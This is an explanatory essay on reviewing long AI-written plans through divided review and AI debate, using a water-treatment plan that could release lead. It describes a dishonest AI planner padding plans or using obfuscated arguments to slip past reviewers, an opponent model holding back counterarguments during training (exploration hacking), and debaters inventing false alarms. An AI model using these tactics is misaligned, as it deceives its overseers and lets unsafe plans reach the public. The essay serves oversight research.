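Reviewers can limit this drawback by using random units in addition to sensible ones. The treatment specialist first reviews the treatment steps together, where she is most likely to find ordinary mistakes. Reviewers then check the random or planned units for interactions across departments. These reviewers could also consult the full plan, since looking up the surrounding code seems to have reduced false alarms in the experiment by di Biase and colleagues.

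False alarms matter more as the number of units grows. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to a harmless unit 2 percent of the time, and a single objection stops the plan. Reviewers would then stop a harmless plan 6 percent of the time if it had three units and 45 percent of the time if it had 30. Someone therefore has to look into each objection before it stops the plan, and whoever does this needs to see all the steps involved.

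AI reviewers would make it practical to review 30 or even 10,900 units. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, so adding more of their readings would resemble the case in which either every reviewer knows the chemistry or none does.

The planner still writes the steps, so it can pad the plan with trivial ones to make two given steps less likely to land in the same unit. If the utility's plan grows from 12 steps to 24, a random division into units of four puts steps 3 and 9 together 13 percent of the time instead of 27. Each division also produces twice as many units, so reviewers who can review 30 units get through five divisions instead of ten. Their chance of seeing the pair together at least once drops from 96 to 50 percent.

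Reviewers could merge trivial steps before the draw, or set the number of units according to the length of the plan, so that padding delays the planner. Merging works only if reviewers can tell which steps are trivial, and ending phosphate dosing looks trivial to anyone who doesn't know about lead.

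## Letting an opponent challenge the planner's division

Random divisions take many draws because nobody knows where to look. A second AI system that understood the plan as well as the planner does could point straight to steps 3 and 9. If developers rewarded this opponent for finding faults, the planner could keep choosing the division, and the opponent would have a reason to challenge that choice.

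The best-studied version of this idea is *AI debate*. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue over a question in front of a person, who decides which was more truthful and useful. One side wins only if the other loses. In plan review, the planner would argue that its plan is safe, the opponent would argue that it isn't, and the reviewer would judge.

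Debate is attractive for long plans because the debaters can reveal small parts of an answer that is too long for the judge to read. An opponent could show the reviewer steps 3 and 9, whichever review units they fall in, and add that chloramine will release lead once the phosphate stops. The reviewer would have two steps and one sentence to consider. But if an AI system chooses each action only after taking the previous one, each action needs its own debate. The lead would then come up in the debate on step 9 only if someone mentioned what step 3 had already done to the water.

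### Splitting a claim and contesting one part

Debate can also settle some claims that are too large for a person to check. Suppose the planner claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It has to say how many of them are below 500,000. If it gives the true figure, 41,538, it must claim 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many, and the opponent challenges that half. The planner then splits that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds the two sides disagree about a single number. The reviewer checks whether that number is prime.

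Here the planner divides the claim and the opponent picks the part to contest. Irving and colleagues proved that debates like this can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class that includes which side wins Go when the number of turns is limited. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. For real debaters, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

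### A flaw that nobody can find

The opponent could refute the false count because it knew the true counts. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a planner can win when the opponent knows that a claim is false but can't tell which part is false.

The division of RSA-2048 that could mislead an overseer in iterated amplification also works as a tactic in debate. An opponent that knows the quick tests can easily refute the claim that the number is prime. But suppose the planner says that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and the number's square root. One of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which. If it guesses, the planner splits the chosen range in the same way. If the two ranges always look equally likely to contain the factor, the opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row.

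The planner hasn't located the factor either. It has turned an easy question into hard ones just by choosing how to divide it. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

An honest argument can look much the same to a reviewer as a dishonest one. An honest debater might show that RSA-2048 isn't prime by proving a lemma, then proving that the lemma makes the quick test reliable. The dishonest side can reply that one of those steps is wrong, though it can't say which. The reviewer then has two long arguments, each with an objection that doesn't identify a faulty step. She could tell them apart only by checking every step.

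This happened in practice when people debated physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. For every problem in the study, it seemed possible to build a flawed argument for a wrong answer such that neither debater could find the flaw without checking every part of the argument.

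A debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Similar moves split each assertion into two more. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which one is false, so each looks 99.9 percent likely to be true. Barnes has since become less sure that this method works for every claim. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she called it plausible that the method fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

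### Writing out every step first

In *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the task comes with instructions that set its division into steps before the debate begins. The planner follows them and writes down every step in a form that a person could judge. The opponent points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the person judges only that step. If people's judgments are consistent, the number of judgments needed stays the same however long the record is.

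One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out studies with clear flaws. Suppose the planner leaves one out and predicts that 75 percent of people would call it clearly flawed. If the opponent disagrees with that prediction, it stops the debate there, and human raters judge the study to check whether 75 percent was about right.

The method also covers plans. In the version of the caffeine example where the AI system writes its own plan, the instructions are to check that every step, with its justification, is clearly correct. The water plan would pass under similar instructions, since steps 3 and 9 are each acceptable alone. Instructions to check every pair of steps would produce 66 checks, and the opponent could direct a chemist to the one that mattered. In a plan of 1,200 steps, it could pick one pair out of 719,400. With an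 opponent, thorough instructions take little work to enforce, but whoever writes them still decides which steps anyone has to consider together.

The method covers only tasks that people could have judged in full, given enough time, because the planner has to write out the whole record and the opponent has to search it. It also needs many more judgments if judges vary in their answers and the verdict depends on every answer. Suppose a plan passes only if all 66 pairs do. If the chance that a judge passes each pair falls from 100 to 99 percent, the chance that the plan passes falls to 52 percent. When a verdict is this sensitive to small changes, keeping the method's guarantee no longer saves any judgments.

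### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, the planner can divide a claim during the debate and choose which part to pursue. The opponent's only task is to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The planner earns a reward for correctly saying whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the reward grows with the estimate's error (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*).

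Suppose the planner splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and falsely claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent replies that one of the ranges does, and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of being empty. To earn much from the lie, the planner has to name a range for which that estimate is badly wrong. It doesn't know where the factor is, so the range it names is almost certainly empty, the estimate is almost exactly right, and the planner earns next to nothing.

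A dishonest opponent can do the same to a true claim. If a proof rests on 1,000 lemmas, all true, the opponent can say that one of them is false and that each is 99.9 percent likely to be true. Every estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so an honest planner earns almost nothing too. The method works only if the planner can find a *stable* division, in which small errors about the parts change the whole only slightly. A planner that can't find one loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, since a dishonest planner gains nothing from an unstable division.

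Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected a faulty definition of stability in the original 2025 theorem. The corrected version's guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also allows the opponent computation that grows at least eightfold with each extra part, a factor of about 69 billion for twelve parts. This allowance is an upper limit, and a real opponent might need far less, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the number of parts stays small.

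Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the method doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. Reviewers could always have been safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognising the honest arguments among them, and a stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She allowed that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

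An attempt to train AI systems this way also went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long reading passages. The smallest opponent's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the planner's reward stayed mostly at or below zero. In a sample debate, the planner's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. These models are far behind current ones, and the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments, so it can't show whether the method would stop them. But the drift is a warning for plan review, because answers to the wrong sub-claims don't show whether the original claim is true.

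### Rejecting a division that is too sensitive

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the opponent challenge the division. The planner divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the verdict depends too much on small errors, the planner loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, according to a fixed formula, and the debate continues on that one. After an agreed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

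For instance, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the planner says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the planner must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26 percent chance of hitting an error, even if it doesn't know which papers the planner is wrong about. But if the planner says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 2 percent chance of finding it.

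The measure behind this is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, written ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. If the opponent picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to these weights, and the planner's verdict is wrong, the planner's errors carry at least 1 of the total weight ρ, so the opponent finds one with probability at least 1/ρ.

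For a two-thirds majority of *n* sub-claims, at least *n*/6 must be wrong to overturn the verdict. Each of the 2*n*/3 sub-claims that the planner calls true gets a weight of 6/*n*, so the sensitivity is 4. If all *n* sub-claims have to be true, any single error overturns the verdict, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is *n*.

| What has to be true | Planner's answers | Errors that overturn the verdict | Sensitivity | Minimum chance that one pick finds an error |
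|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 sub-claims | 66 true | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most of 99 sub-claims | 50 true | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All of 12 sub-claims | 12 true | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| All of 78 sub-claims | 78 true | 1 | 78 | 1.3% |

The robust computations that Chen and colleagues can check without an opponent also have low sensitivity. If more than a tenth of the answers must be wrong to change the result, the sensitivity is at most 10.

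When sub-claims have sub-claims of their own, the opponent has to pick correctly at every level. With *d* levels, its chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. If the sensitivity ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 runs give a 95 percent chance of catching the planner at least once. That is far fewer than the 970,299 claims there would be at the bottom level if each claim had 99 sub-claims.

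Li and colleagues also proved that no other method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. When every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, a method that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgments, or 58 in the three-level example. This total includes both the judgments people make and those the opponent predicts for itself.

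This method improves on prover-estimator debate in ways that matter for a city with one water plan to approve. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, and an honest opponent does well whatever strategy the planner uses. The opponent needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which answers are wrong.

### "Every part is safe"

Li and colleagues don't discuss plans divided for review, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. The obvious rule is to approve a plan if every reviewer approves her unit. Under that rule, the planner is claiming that every part is safe, and that claim has the highest possible sensitivity. If the water utility makes one claim for each of its twelve steps, the sensitivity is 12. If it adds a claim for each of the 66 pairs of steps, there are 78 claims, and the plan can be rejected over any one of them.

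Picking claims at random then wastes effort. The opponent would need 233 random picks for a 95 percent chance of finding one false claim among the 78, but it would be certain to see that claim if it read all 78 once. If the limit on sensitivity were 10, the planner would lose immediately, even if its plan were harmless.

High sensitivity is a much smaller problem if the opponent can recognise false claims by reading them. An AI system could read 78 claims in seconds. It could probably also read the 720,600 claims for the steps and pairs of a 1,200-step plan, then send the reviewer the worst ones, as in doubly-efficient debate. The limit Li and colleagues proved matters most when the opponent can check claims only by asking people one at a time, or when it can't tell from reading a claim whether it is true, as with the factors of RSA-2048.

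The planner might also divide the evidence instead of the plan. Suppose nine laboratories test the water that the finished plan would produce by running it through old lead pipes. All nine find little lead, and the reviewer accepts the majority result. At least five would have to be wrong to change the verdict, so the sensitivity is 9/5, or 1.8. If the verdict is wrong, an opponent who audits one laboratory at random has at least a 56 percent chance of finding an error. The theory handles this kind of argument well, and each test covers steps 3 and 9 together. But few plans can be tested as a whole in advance. If all nine laboratories used new pipes, every report could be accurate and the plan could still be dangerous.

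### True answers that don't settle the question

The new pipes illustrate a more serious problem for plan review than high sensitivity. Li and colleagues assume that correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct answer to the whole claim. They use this assumption to prove that a false conclusion must contain at least one false sub-claim for the opponent to find.

If the utility submits only its twelve claims about single steps, all of them are true, including the claims that step 3 and step 9 are each safe on their own. The error is in the unstated assumption that steps which are safe alone are safe together. Because the opponent can pick only from the submitted sub-claims, its chance of catching the planner is zero, rather than 1 in 12.

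The theory allows for this objection. The rule for combining the answers must reject any division, even a valid one, unless people can easily verify that its parts settle the whole. A strict reviewer would therefore refuse the twelve claims. She would also have grounds to refuse the 78, since three steps together might do harm that no two of them do. The planner would need 4,095 claims to cover every possible group of the twelve steps. Even those would settle the question only if each one accounted for everything outside the plan that affects the result, such as the organic matter in the city's water.

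In practice, the reviewer will have to accept a division she can't show to be complete, so she needs someone with a reason to look for what it leaves out.

### Rewarding an opponent for naming a missing interaction

Suppose the opponent could also reply that every sub-claim is true but the list omits a harmful interaction. It would have to name the steps and explain how they cause harm together, and the debate would then be about that explanation. The opponent would win if it convinced the reviewer and lose otherwise.

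The physics debates led to a similar rule. Dishonest debaters had made statements that were each correct but misleading together, and their opponents had no good reply because they had to contest a single statement. The organisers therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything said in that round, and an opponent could contest that instead. In plan review, an opponent could use such a question to argue that a plan is unsafe even if each of its twelve steps is safe.

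For the water plan, this would work well if the opponent knew the chemistry. The opponent would name steps 3 and 9, leaving the reviewer one pair to consider instead of 66. The planner would gain nothing from putting the steps in different units and little from padding the plan.

The opponent would need the full text of the plan, since a summary might not mention the chloramine. It would also need to know, or be able to work out, that chloramine releases lead from old pipes when there is no phosphate. In 2000, an opponent that relied on the standard account of the crust inside the pipes would probably have missed this, as the engineers did.

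Irving has said that debate needs some guarantee that the opponent knows what the planner knows. He and Brown-Cohen assume that the planner and opponent are the same model or similar ones, and he suggests letting the opponent see the planner's thoughts or the information the planner used. If the planner is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the opponent can't defend against. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on the two sides having equal abilities, or on one of them being truthful.

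A copy of the planner comes closest to meeting Irving's condition, but it shares the planner's blind spots, so it is more useful against interactions that the planner is hiding than against those it has overlooked. The copy might also hold back good counterarguments during training because it doesn't want people to know about them. This would be an example of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy during training so that training doesn't reinforce it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem and lists several ideas for addressing it, but nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

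The opponent would also have to convince a reviewer who may never have heard of lead dioxide. Experiments on debate are only partly encouraging. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive results come from tests in which the judge couldn't see the reference material, which the paper calls an artificial barrier. In piecewise review the barrier is real, because the reviewer of operating costs hasn't seen step 3, and an opponent can help her by quoting it. But Buhl and colleagues report that the gains have not carried over to tests where judges had the same or nearly the same information as the debaters. Those judges are more like a reviewer who has read both steps and still doesn't see the danger.

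An opponent that wins by naming interactions will also name some that don't exist, because on a harmless plan a false alarm is its only way to win. In the earlier example of 100 plans, 20 had a harmful pair, and a boundary hid the pair in ten of those. Suppose the opponent always finds a hidden pair when there is one and invents a plausible one when there isn't, and the reviewer judges nine out of ten objections correctly. She will stop nine of the ten harmful plans that used to pass, along with eight of the 80 harmless ones. That would usually be a good trade, but it depends on her being right nine times out of ten about effects she had never considered.

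The opponent could make that much harder for her. To show that two steps interact, it has to break its explanation into parts, and choosing those parts gives it the same freedom that caused trouble when the planner had it. It could defend an imaginary interaction with 1,024 plausible statements, only one of them false, and an honest planner might be unable to find the false one. The reviewer could limit the sensitivity of these explanations too, but a true account of the lead might also fail such a test, because it is a chain of claims about the chemistry of the pipes and fails if any one of them is false. The opponent would do better with evidence about the combination as a whole, such as several independent tests on old pipes, if anyone has run them.

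Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead its audience. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that how true evidence is framed affects how people interpret it, and that a protocol can secure a correct verdict and accurate statements without controlling what else the debate conveys. A planner that loses the argument over steps 3 and 9 could still leave the reviewer thinking that the rest of its plan has passed a hard test, when the opponent may have examined only the two steps that were easiest to attack.

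How much this matters depends on how much harm a single missed interaction would do. Buhl and colleagues argue that training through debate could limit the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and that this might be enough where a few mistakes do little damage. Their example is an AI system that does research in an offline data centre, which its developers reset after each task. If such a system gets one task in a hundred wrong, the developers may be able to correct the result and continue training. But if the one wrong answer in a hundred is a water utility's plan, the utility discovers the mistake when lead appears in the tap water.
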